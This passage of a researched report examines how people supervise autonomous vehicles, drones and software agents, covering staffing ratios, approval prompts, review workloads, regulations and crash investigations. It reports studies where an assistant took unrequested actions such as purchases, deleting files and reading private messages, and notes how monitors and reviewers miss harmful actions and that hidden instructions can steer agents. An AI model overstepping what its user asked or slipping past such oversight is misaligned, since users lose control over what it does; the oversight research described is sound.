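Tesla is the only one of the seven that says its staff may drive a vehicle remotely on the road. This is a last resort for rare cases in which every other option has failed, and it lets staff move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and the software limits them to 10 miles an hour. At that speed, the car travels about 1.3 metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds. Waymo has a narrower tool that can prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but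 it says nobody has used the tool outside training.

The companies also disagree about how long a person can do this work:

| Company | Working pattern |
|---|---|
| Aurora | 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week, with breaks away from the desk |
| Waymo | Staggered shifts of about 9 hours, and agents can log out when tired |
| Tesla | About 7.5 hours at the desk, plus two 15-minute breaks and lunch |
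| May Mobility | A 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch |

None of the letters gives error rates by hour of shift, so it's unclear from them which pattern works best. The experiments on attention support May Mobility's frequent breaks, but they mostly tested continuous watching, which is more monotonous than answering occasional requests. Twelve-hour shifts mean fewer handovers between staff. Aurora could find out whether that makes up for the tiredness by comparing answers from the first and last hours.

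### Who checks the answers

Waymo measures the accuracy and speed of agents' answers. Its team leaders review a sample of events and hold monthly coaching sessions. Trained staff at Tesla audit random cases, and the company takes people off live work for coaching if they lack knowledge. May Mobility records every shift on video and turns badly handled requests into training simulations. None of the letters describes a second person checking an answer before the vehicle uses it.

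The companies rely on the vehicle for that immediate check. They all claim that their software will not follow dangerous advice. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed following a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that path.

This check works when the advice conflicts with something the vehicle can perceive, but it is much weaker when the advice concerns what the vehicle was unsure about. If a robot can't tell whether police tape closes a pavement, and a supervisor wrongly tells it that the way is open, the robot has no better information on which to reject the answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a similar case in which a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information (covered later in the case reports). A small on-board model will be unsure more often, so it offers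 less protection against its supervisors' mistakes.

In 2025 Waymo also had an audit by TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, whose auditors spent several days at a remote assistance site. They assessed training, daily practice, and whether the work counted as assistance rather than driving, and confirmed that Waymo followed an industry consortium's best practice. Such an audit can show that a company follows its procedures, but it doesn't measure how often agents are wrong, and Waymo's account of the audit gives no error rate.

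Waymo immediately decertifies any agent who makes a mistake and requires them to retrain. This removes people who need training, but it may also discourage agents from reporting their own errors, which could affect what reviewers find. Aurora promises not to punish staff who report tiredness or safety concerns, which seems more likely to reveal problems.

### The number that all seven withheld

Markey asked how often vehicles request help and how often a person's answer changes the driving plan. All seven companies refused to say. Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine claims that the vehicles drive themselves, and that the public can't judge the risk without the figures.

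Waymo and Tesla call the figures trade secrets, and Waymo adds that competitors could use them to track its engineering progress. Nuro says that disclosing operational details could create security weaknesses. May Mobility argues that comparisons could mislead because the rates change quickly and each company measures them differently.

Waymo also objects that a raw count means little, because its cars request help even when they can proceed confidently and resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. This is a good argument against publishing the raw count alone. More useful figures would be the number of requests that reach a person, the share of those whose answers the vehicle uses, the time each takes and the longest waits. A common definition would also answer May Mobility's objection. Secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold a detailed log from competitors than to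 withhold an annual total from a regulator.

Without those figures, a staffing ratio says very little. Two invented fleets can have the same ratio and very different workloads:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles on the road per person | 43 | 43 |
| Requests from each vehicle | One every five hours | One every hour |
| Time per request | 20 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Work per person per hour | 3 minutes | 65 minutes |

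People in fleet A have almost nothing to do, while fleet B's backlog grows every hour. A staffing ratio of 43 to 1 is therefore not enough evidence for a critic to call the staffing reckless or for a company to claim it proves autonomy.

Waymo's published figures set an upper limit on how much help its cars get from agents. The cars complete about 400,000 paid trips a week, or 34 an hour for each agent on duty. If agents are busy no more than 70% of the time, they spend an average of at most about 74 seconds on each trip. The real figure could be far lower, since agents need spare capacity for busy periods and the senior team does other work.

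Motional, another robotaxi company, reported that about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that about 6% do now. These are shares, so they don't show how many sessions there were. If the number of other sessions per mile stayed the same, total sessions per mile fell by almost nine-tenths. If other sessions became more common, the total could have fallen much less.

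Markey also criticises the companies over delays and licences. One-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds across the companies that answered, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. Motional's delay was 300 milliseconds from car to person but 80 in the other direction. The car sends pictures while the person sends back only a short instruction, so a supervisor's view may be out of date even if the reply is fast. Markey's office cites research in which a 300-millisecond delay could make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard sets out an equivalent limit for remote assistance.

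Waymo's agents in the Philippines hold local driving licences and train on American road rules. Markey considers this an unprecedented risk. Someone who has never learned to drive in the United States could plausibly misread a school bus or a four-way stop. But no public data compare the errors of agents with and without American licences, and Markey does not say in his report whether the agent in the school bus case had an American licence.

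### Delivery drones and pavement robots

American rules for small drones ordinarily require the crew to keep the aircraft in sight, and a person may fly only one at a time without a waiver. Delivery companies rely on individual approvals that relax both requirements. The ratio in such an approval is the maximum number of aircraft one pilot may oversee, which can be far more than the number usually in the air.

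In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed a general rule, Part 108, for drone flights beyond visual line of sight. It would move much of the responsibility from individual pilots to the company, which would appoint an operations supervisor and flight coordinators. Under the simpler of the rule's two forms of approval, a company could have at most 100 active delivery drones. That limit applies to the whole fleet and doesn't set how many drones one person can supervise.

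A drone's fallback also gives its supervisor less time to respond. In the storm described earlier, stopped pavement robots waited an average of 13.5 minutes for help. A drone hovering with eight minutes of battery left couldn't wait that long, so it must be able to land or return without an answer from its supervisor. The number of staff needed in an emergency then depends on how often drones can't land or return on their own.

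Some pavement robots have relied on people to make up for weak on-board software. In 2019 the San Francisco Chronicle reported that Kiwi, a delivery company in Berkeley, had workers in Colombia who set waypoints for its robots every five to ten seconds. Each worker could handle up to three robots. This is far more work than answering occasional requests, and a robot would be stranded within seconds if the link failed.

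Current figures are harder to find. Serve Robotics publishes no ratio, and the figure of 100 remote operators given earlier for Starship dates from 2018 and is too old to apply to its current fleet. A new operator would do better to run 20 robots for a month and record every request than to copy either company.

### One supervisor and a team of robots

Two American military research programmes that ended in 2021 tested what one person could do with many robots and poor communications. In DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, teams sent robots into tunnels, city basements and caves to find objects such as backpacks and dummies representing survivors. Only one person per team could direct the robots and see their data.

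Rock and concrete blocked radio signals, so many teams had their robots drop small relays as they went. A robot that lost contact kept exploring on its own, then came back into range to send its findings. The supervisor set priorities and decided which possible finds to report. In the final, the two leading teams each scored 23 of a possible 40 points in an hour, and the CERBERUS team won on a tie-break.

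The robots could continue without help because their teams had planned for them to lose contact. A delivery robot in a basement might also finish a simple task and send its question later. But the caves had no traffic, a robot that failed mostly damaged itself, and the best teams still missed many of the objects. Nobody ran the same course with two supervisors, so the contest can't show how much a second one would have helped.

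DARPA's other programme, OFFSET, sent swarms of small drones and ground robots through mock towns. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and her colleagues studied whether one person could command a swarm of about 100. The commander chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and the software assigned robots to it, so the commander didn't steer them individually.

Adams and colleagues estimated workload from wearable sensors that recorded signs such as heart rate, because interrupting the commander with questions would have disrupted the exercise. The 3% overload rate mentioned earlier comes from one demanding exercise in this work. Other people launched the robots, changed batteries and watched for safety, so "one person and 100 robots" describes only the command post.

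In January 2025 Saab and the Swedish armed forces announced software meant to let soldiers control up to 100 drones at once. But that September the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian units using swarm software in combat usually flew three drones with a crew of three. Without the software, the same mission would have taken about nine people. The Ukrainian figure is probably a better guide to staffing under jamming and real danger, though neither report measured how often crews missed errors.

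### Rules that fix a ratio

Governments can regulate the number of staff, the speed of the response or the vehicle's behaviour when no help comes.

| Rules | Staff per vehicle | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| China, trial guidelines of 2023 | At least one remote safety officer for three driverless taxis | None |
| Germany, law of 2021 | No number | "Without delay", but no number |
| Texas, in force since May 2026 | No number | No number |
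| California, in force since July 2026 | No number | 30 seconds to answer emergency officials |
| California's SB 1246, in force from July 2028 | No number | Immediate dispatch of a technician, with arrival times still to be set |

China's ratio comes from its Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). They require a safety officer inside most autonomous vehicles that carry passengers or freight, but let driverless taxis use remote safety officers. Their introduction cites China's safety and transport laws as the basis for the guidelines, not research on how many vehicles a person can supervise.

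Chinese practice has since moved towards more vehicles per remote assistant. Pony.ai, a robotaxi company, told investors in 2025 that it was aiming for 30 by the end of the year, ten times the number in the guidelines. Newer Chinese rules require more of the vehicle itself. According to electrive's *China introduces new regulations for autonomous driving* (2026), vehicles at Level 4, which drive themselves within set conditions, must work without human intervention, though remote assistance is allowed. Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026) reports that Shenzhen's revised regulations, in force since 1 July, make driverless taxis possible across the city. A mandatory national safety standard follows in July 2027.

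California nearly adopted a ratio too. An early version of SB 1246, a state autonomous vehicle bill, required one remote assistant or driver for every three passenger vehicles, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)*. A later version required one for every five. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Waymo had about 1,200 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area. If all of them were on the road, the later version would have required 240 people on duty for that area alone, more than three times as many as Waymo had on duty worldwide in February.

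The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) discusses the evidence for the ratio, Bogg and Birrell's experiment on watching three to nine vehicles. The committee recommended removing the ratio, partly because the same research suggested higher numbers were still safe and partly because vehicles will improve.

The experiment gives neither side much support, because its participants watched continuously and passed problems to someone else, whereas Waymo's agents answer requests and don't watch. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* notes that earlier estimates ranged from 2 to 12 vehicles per person, largely because most studies had mixed watching with helping. A legislature that used the experiment's result to set staffing for a request queue would also be mixing the two tasks.

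SEIU, the union that sponsored the bill, argued that the new remote jobs should be in the United States because the vehicles replace American drivers. That is a legitimate aim for a law, but it is separate from whether a ratio makes the vehicles safer.

An inspector can check a ratio of staff to vehicles by counting people, and the ratio stops a company from cutting staff because of an optimistic forecast. However, a company whose vehicles rarely need help must have as many staff per vehicle as one whose vehicles often do. A person who draws paths around roadworks also counts the same as one who checks whether a cabin is clean.

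### Rules that fix a response time

California's 30-second rule comes from a 2024 law that took effect on 1 July 2026. Companies must answer an emergency telephone line within 30 seconds, and a firefighter or police officer beside a vehicle must be able to reach a person through the vehicle just as quickly. If officials tell a company to keep its vehicles out of an area, it has two minutes to instruct the fleet. The industry's trade association argued that legislators should see how these rules worked before adding a staffing ratio. In *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, the Reason Foundation also preferred rules about performance to what it called "arbitrary prescriptions".

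A response-time rule lets each company decide how to comply, such as by hiring more people, reducing requests or pooling staff across cities. But the rule covers calls from officials, not requests from vehicles, so a company could answer every firefighter in 20 seconds and still leave a robot waiting at a kerb for an hour. Answering a call also doesn't mean the vehicle has been moved.

SB 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September, goes further. It will require companies to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions identified in their own planning (final text reproduced in GovBuddy, *SB 1246*, 2026). They must also have enough staff to respond "immediately" to every call or incident, unless a wider telecommunications failure cuts the vehicles off.

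The law doesn't define "immediate", and the queueing calculations showed that no finite team can guarantee an immediate answer to requests that arrive at random. A regulator could make the rule workable by requiring, for example, that people answer 99% of requests within a minute during the busiest hour. The rule also makes an exception for network failures. A storm or power cut can cause a surge in requests and break the link at the same time, so the vehicles' own fallback has to handle that case.

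Technicians must set off at once when a vehicle crashes or blocks the road, or when an emergency official requests one. An earlier version of the law would have required companies to move an obstructing vehicle within 5 minutes if it could still drive and within 30 if it needed towing. The transport committee thought fixed times were unreasonable because of traffic. The final law requires the Department of Motor Vehicles to set guidelines by July 2028 that account for location, severity and local fleet size. A court can still fine a company up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician.

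The evidence for these rules is mostly incidents. The Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* cites a vehicle stranded near a grass fire in August 2025, which took a highway patrol officer about half an hour to reach and move. It also cites the San Francisco blackout, covered in the case reports, when some emergency staff waited on hold for up to 53 minutes. These cases are good evidence that officials need to reach someone quickly, but they don't show that 30 seconds is better than 15 or 60, and nobody seems to have tested the alternatives.

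Companies must also warn local authorities when a shared fault affects the fleet. In *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance was concerned that an earlier definition, which covered any fault with the potential to affect "multiple" vehicles, would overload officials with minor notices. The final version requires a "substantial number" of stopped or unsafe vehicles in one area, which reduces unnecessary warnings but may also exclude some that officials need.

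The law's licence rules distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. A remote driver must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. The law's introductory findings state that people who give any remote input should be in the country, but its binding section covers only remote drivers. Waymo's agents in the Philippines can therefore keep giving advice.

The state will publish quarterly statistics for each company, based on records of technicians' response times, stopped vehicles and obstructions. An earlier version of the law would also have required monthly counts of incidents in which remote staff took control. The final law doesn't require companies to publish how often their vehicles request help, so the figure Markey wanted will probably stay private.

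### Rules about what the vehicle must do alone

Germany's 2021 law requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off an autonomous vehicle and approve its manoeuvres remotely. When the vehicle can't continue without breaking traffic rules, it must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The vehicle must not carry out an approved manoeuvre that would endanger people, and it must reach a safe state if the radio link fails.

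The law therefore requires a fallback and specifies what a request must contain, but leaves the company to work out how many supervisors it needs. This suits machines with poor connections, since the vehicle has to remain safe without an answer. However, the on-board system must be able to identify a sensible manoeuvre. A robot that can't do this would meet the safety duty by stopping, but would still need a person to work out how it should proceed.

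Texas also regulates mainly through requirements on the vehicle. Since 28 May 2026, companies have needed state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially. FOX 4's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026) lists conditions including a recording device, compliance with traffic law and the ability to reach a safe stopped state after a system failure. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) adds that companies need emergency response plans, and links the rules to incidents in which robotaxis blocked first responders. The public can report serious safety concerns to the state, which gives it a source of information other than the companies.

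The United States still has no federal standards for remote assistance. Streetsblog USA reports that in July the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration identified a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency workers, and later that month said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. The article argues that the standards should define what a remote helper may authorise, how the company records it and how quickly it can withdraw that authority. A standard could also require every company to count requests for help in the same way, giving regulators the measurements they need to judge any staffing level.

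## How people approve and interrupt software agents

Driverless-vehicle companies don't publish how often their vehicles request help. More information is available about software agents, because the program that requests permission can log every answer. An agent on a laptop or phone might edit files, run commands or send messages for a single user, who also supervises it.

### Approving first or interrupting later

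When the agent chooses an action, the program that runs it can pause and show an approval prompt. The user can allow the action once, refuse it, or allow every action of that kind from then on. With automatic approval, the agent works without prompts, and the user interrupts if something looks wrong. The agent has already started by then, whereas an approval prompt can let the user stop an error before it does damage.

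Some products only ask "Allow this action?", which leaves users guessing, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Others show the raw command, which few people outside software can judge. Programmers can't always judge it either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it also approves any code hidden in the script.

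Prompts also take a lot of attention. In an experiment described below, people spent about 8 seconds on each one. If an agent asked every 10 seconds, fan-out would be 10 ÷ 8 + 1, or just over two agents per person, and that person could do nothing else.

Most of these agents call large models on remote servers, so their records are evidence about people's limited attention but not about the error rates of small on-device models.

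### When a weaker model can ask for help

Nobody seems to have published similar records for agents that run a small model on the device and pass hard steps to a larger one. Apple divides work this way, but it has not reported how often its agents need the larger model or how users supervise them.

The closest experiment used remote models of different ability. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tested a Microsoft prototype that browses the web, writes code and handles files. They gave it 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that often require web searches, and had a language model play the user. This simulated user commented on the agent's plan, answered its requests for help, and gave a final answer if the agent had none.

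| Simulated user | Tasks completed | Tasks in which the agent asked for help | Requests per task when it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | – | – |
| A stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| The same model with extra information about the task | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

The extra information helped more than the stronger model did, but it included a plan written by a person who had solved the task, which a real user would rarely have. The simulated user also sometimes revealed the answer.

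The agent received more help than the request counts show. With the stronger model as its user, it completed about 20 more tasks but asked for help in only seven. Most of the gain therefore probably came from comments on its plans or from final answers that the simulated user supplied.

The agent also asked too rarely to catch most of its failures. It failed 57% of tasks even with the stronger model available. Its developers had instructed it to try everything else before interrupting the user, which saves the user's attention but leaves many errors undetected. Elapsed time might be a useful extra signal of when to ask. On a different set of web tasks, successful attempts took a median of 114 seconds and failed ones took 237. A device with little computing power could easily measure elapsed time, though Mozannar and colleagues didn't test it as a reason to ask.

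The success rates in this experiment are a poor guide to what a current agent would achieve with a busy person, because the models are now old and the simulated user answers at once and never gets tired.

### What the companies' own records show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with the company's models, including its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code requires the user's approval before each action. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

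Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent and typically lasts about 45 seconds, though the longest 0.1% exceeded 45 minutes at their peak.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for trouble. This is plausible, but they may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks. Only 32% of interruptions were to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, while 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% share also holds for experienced users, they corrected the agent or supplied missing context in only about 3% of turns. The records don't show how many errors users failed to notice.

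Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request and 12% were to get missing passwords or other access. A larger remote model could help an on-device agent choose an approach, but however good that model was, the agent would still need its user to clarify vague requests and supply passwords.

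Anthropic was measuring its own product and used its own model to classify the interactions, which its staff couldn't inspect by hand for privacy reasons. It also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily improving safety. The figures on automatic approval are more reliable than the explanation for them, because it is easier to record whether people turned the setting on than why they did.

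In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI also published figures on its own staff's use of coding agents. Over the previous six months, more than half of successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier identified these tasks, and the analysis left out those with uncertain outcomes. The figure doesn't separate rescuing a stuck agent from changing the goal. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Neither figure shows how long each intervention took, so an operator can't use them to calculate how many agents one person can supervise.

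### Approval by habit

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Careful users would approve the same share if 93% of the proposed actions were sound, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

Of 107 software practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 20.6% said they approved requests by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Both figures may be too low, since people may not notice or admit their inattention.

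Measuring missed errors requires knowing which actions were wrong. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

| Arrangement | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
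|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model reviews actions first | 10 | 53.9% |
| The user sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who were asked to approve every action let through four in ten of the unrequested ones. The reviewing model sent all seven unrequested actions to the user, along with only three legitimate ones, yet people still approved nearly half of the seven. Better filtering reduced the number of prompts but didn't improve people's ability to refuse unrequested actions.

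Advance rules did worst because users chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. Perhaps setting rules made them feel protected, but the experiment didn't test this. Yan also assigned some later recruits directly to this group instead of at random.

Some approvals may have been deliberate. For example, 88% of those who approved every action allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. The study took about 11 minutes and involved no real money, so it can't show how habits develop over months.

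The group that had to approve or block each action also blocked 5.9% of the actions the user had requested. At these rates, requiring approval produces more correct outcomes only if more than about 9% of the agent's actions are wrong, according to the formula for shared decisions given earlier. Approval may still be worthwhile for a more reliable agent if allowing an unwanted action does far more harm than blocking a requested one.

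### Twice the code for the same reviewers

People also supervise coding agents by reviewing their finished work. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague normally examines before merging it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double output with AI.

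Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of the rise may have had causes other than AI, and He and colleagues' main estimate of AI's effect is a 1.46-fold increase.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

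| Share of pull requests | Early in the study | Late in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat. A steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because lenient reviewers would merge faulty code as often as careful reviewers merge sound code.

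Reverts, which undo a merged change, are better evidence because they come after someone has found a problem. Their share of all pull requests fell slightly, which could mean that the remaining review by people and AI was good enough, or that people hadn't yet found the faults.

Rapid growth in pull requests can also hide a rise in faults. The company's pull requests increased by about 9% a month on average. If a faulty change takes three months to discover, each month's reverts relate to work from a time when the monthly number of pull requests was about 23% smaller. If the true share of faulty changes then rose from 2.0% to 2.6% (invented figures), the revert rate would still appear to be 2.0%. The share of AI-written code rose fastest after November 2025, so slow-developing faults in code from that period had at most five months to appear before the study ended.

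The other evidence on code quality is mixed. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests overall, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes corrected old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but not against a gradual decline. The company could learn more by having people re-examine a random sample of changes that reviewers approved without comment.

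Evidence from other projects is also mixed. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found in *Habituation at the Gate* that reviewers approved 30.1% of agents' code early on and 36.8% later, while putting less effort into comments. Their approval rate for human-written code fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this better than justified trust does, but they don't establish which approved changes were faulty.

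*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments than those from humans. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests than of other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very active contributors caused much of it.

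### Asking only about actions that are hard to undo

An agent can save its user's attention by asking for approval only before actions that are difficult to reverse. Magentic-UI's developers labelled each type of action in advance by whether it needs approval. Uploading a file always does and scrolling never does. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so a language model determines whether approval is needed.

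Asking for approval only before irreversible actions could remove nearly all prompts. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions its models take through its public API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. For 1,000 actions at 8 seconds per prompt, approval time would fall from more than two hours to about one minute. People might take longer over each prompt if they saw fewer, but they would have time to do so.

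Many users already make a similar distinction. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. Yan's participants were less consistent. Of the 34 asked to approve every action, 12 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages. Reducing the number of prompts therefore doesn't guarantee that people will refuse dangerous requests.

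Reversibility is also an incomplete measure of harm. Reading private messages changes no files, but nobody can undo the loss of privacy. A reversible error can spread if nobody notices it, for example when other programmers build on a faulty change to shared code.

The software that sorts the actions makes mistakes too. Yan tested a language model that classified tools by their consequences. When a simulated rule banned a category of action, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category. Sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced this to 11% but raised unnecessary prompts from 4% to 7%. Like a robot's escalation threshold, this method did not catch high-confidence mistakes.

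Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that its automatic reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that only about 7% of chats are interrupted. The agent can often respond to a block by choosing a safer action, without involving the user. These figures indicate how much the reviewer reduces the demands on users' attention, but they don't measure how many harmful actions it allows. The programmer Simon Willison considers automatic review better than constant prompts. He worries more that someone could hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

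*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems, and that in 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval. These counts can't show whether manual or automatic approval is safer, because failure reports leave out the times when nothing went wrong.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, asking users about risky ones and forbidding some. It also recommends saving checkpoints, so that users can undo mistakes instead of catching them all in advance. Checkpoints suit a device with little computing power because saving a copy of a file takes storage but doesn't require a larger model or a network link. They are less useful for a delivery robot because, although it can back away from a blocked pavement, it can't undo a collision.

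## Case reports of supervision that failed

After a car hits someone, investigators can often work out what the car and its supervisors did beforehand. Five failures on American and Chinese roads each had a different main cause. Most of the weaknesses were in staffing, communication and fallback actions rather than computing power, so smaller machines can have them too.

### One operator instead of two

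On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent American agency, investigated. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

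| Time before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Driving at about 45 miles an hour | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects the woman, about 107 metres away | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Determines that a collision is imminent, but makes no emergency stop | Still looking down |
| About 1 second | – | Looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | Travelling at 39 miles an hour | Starts to steer left |

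The software labelled the woman as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could soften a crash but not prevent it. The company had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking, so avoiding the crash depended on the operator.

The operator had enough room to stop. At 45 miles an hour, or 20 metres per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly needs about 59 metres. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, which was too late for a driver with that reaction time to begin braking.

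Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. After installing a tablet that made recording simpler, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more test cars. The NTSB found that this made the remaining operator's work more demanding and removed a safeguard.

A second person might not have prevented the crash. In the crew experiment described earlier, pairs missed as many problems as people working alone. The extra recording work doesn't seem to have caused the operator's lapse, because she wasn't using the tablet near the time of the crash. The lapse also doesn't look like the gradual decline in the vigilance experiments, since her phone was streaming a television programme for the whole trip. A colleague in the next seat would most likely have helped by noticing the programme.

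The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. A camera in the car recorded the operator, but managers rarely reviewed such recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings before the crash.

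Random checks would have taken little time. If someone uses a phone for a fifth of each shift, ten one-minute clips chosen at random have an 89% chance of showing it at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Uber resumed testing nine months later with two people in each car, live monitoring of their attention, Volvo's automatic braking switched on and a top speed of 25 miles an hour. It also reran the crash in a simulation with newer software, which braked more than four seconds before impact and avoided the woman. Uber ran the simulation itself, and the company made so many changes at once that nobody can tell which one improved safety most.

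### A wrong answer from a person

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened next:

1. The Waymo car stopped, before any other vehicle did.
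2. Three other cars passed the bus.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed.

No crash occurred, but the agent's one-word answer made the car abandon the correct action it was already taking. The companies had assured Senator Markey that their cars reject dangerous advice, but that safeguard did not help here because the answer settled the point the car was uncertain about.

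The agent worked in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines doesn't explain the error. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't explain it or describe what the agent could see. One guess is that the four cars that had already driven past made the bus look inactive.

A car in this position could ask twice. Suppose that it estimates a 60% chance that the signals are active, and that agents give wrong answers 2% of the time. After one "No", the chance that the signals are active anyway is

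(0.6 × 0.02) ÷ (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.98) = 3%, or about 1 in 34

If a second agent who hasn't seen the first answer also replies "No", the chance falls to about 1 in 1,600. It would fall less if an unclear picture misled both agents. Asking again takes a few more seconds of staff time, while the car stays where it is safe. An operator needs to ask twice only when "No" would release a machine from a stop that protects people.

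The Austin school district had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars around its buses. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 to update their software, but the violations continued. Talk 1370 reported that the NTSB had added a 25 March violation to its investigation. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo refused when the district asked it to keep its cars off the road during school bus hours. The NTSB's preliminary account describes a remote agent's answer only for the 12 January incident, so the cars may have made most of these errors without human help.

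Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. The report was still pending on 9 November 2026, when *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) covered a separate inquiry by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry will examine whether the recall fixed the fault, since most of the incidents came after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. If the car still relied on the agent's answer, even a perfect software update would not have prevented the 12 January violation.

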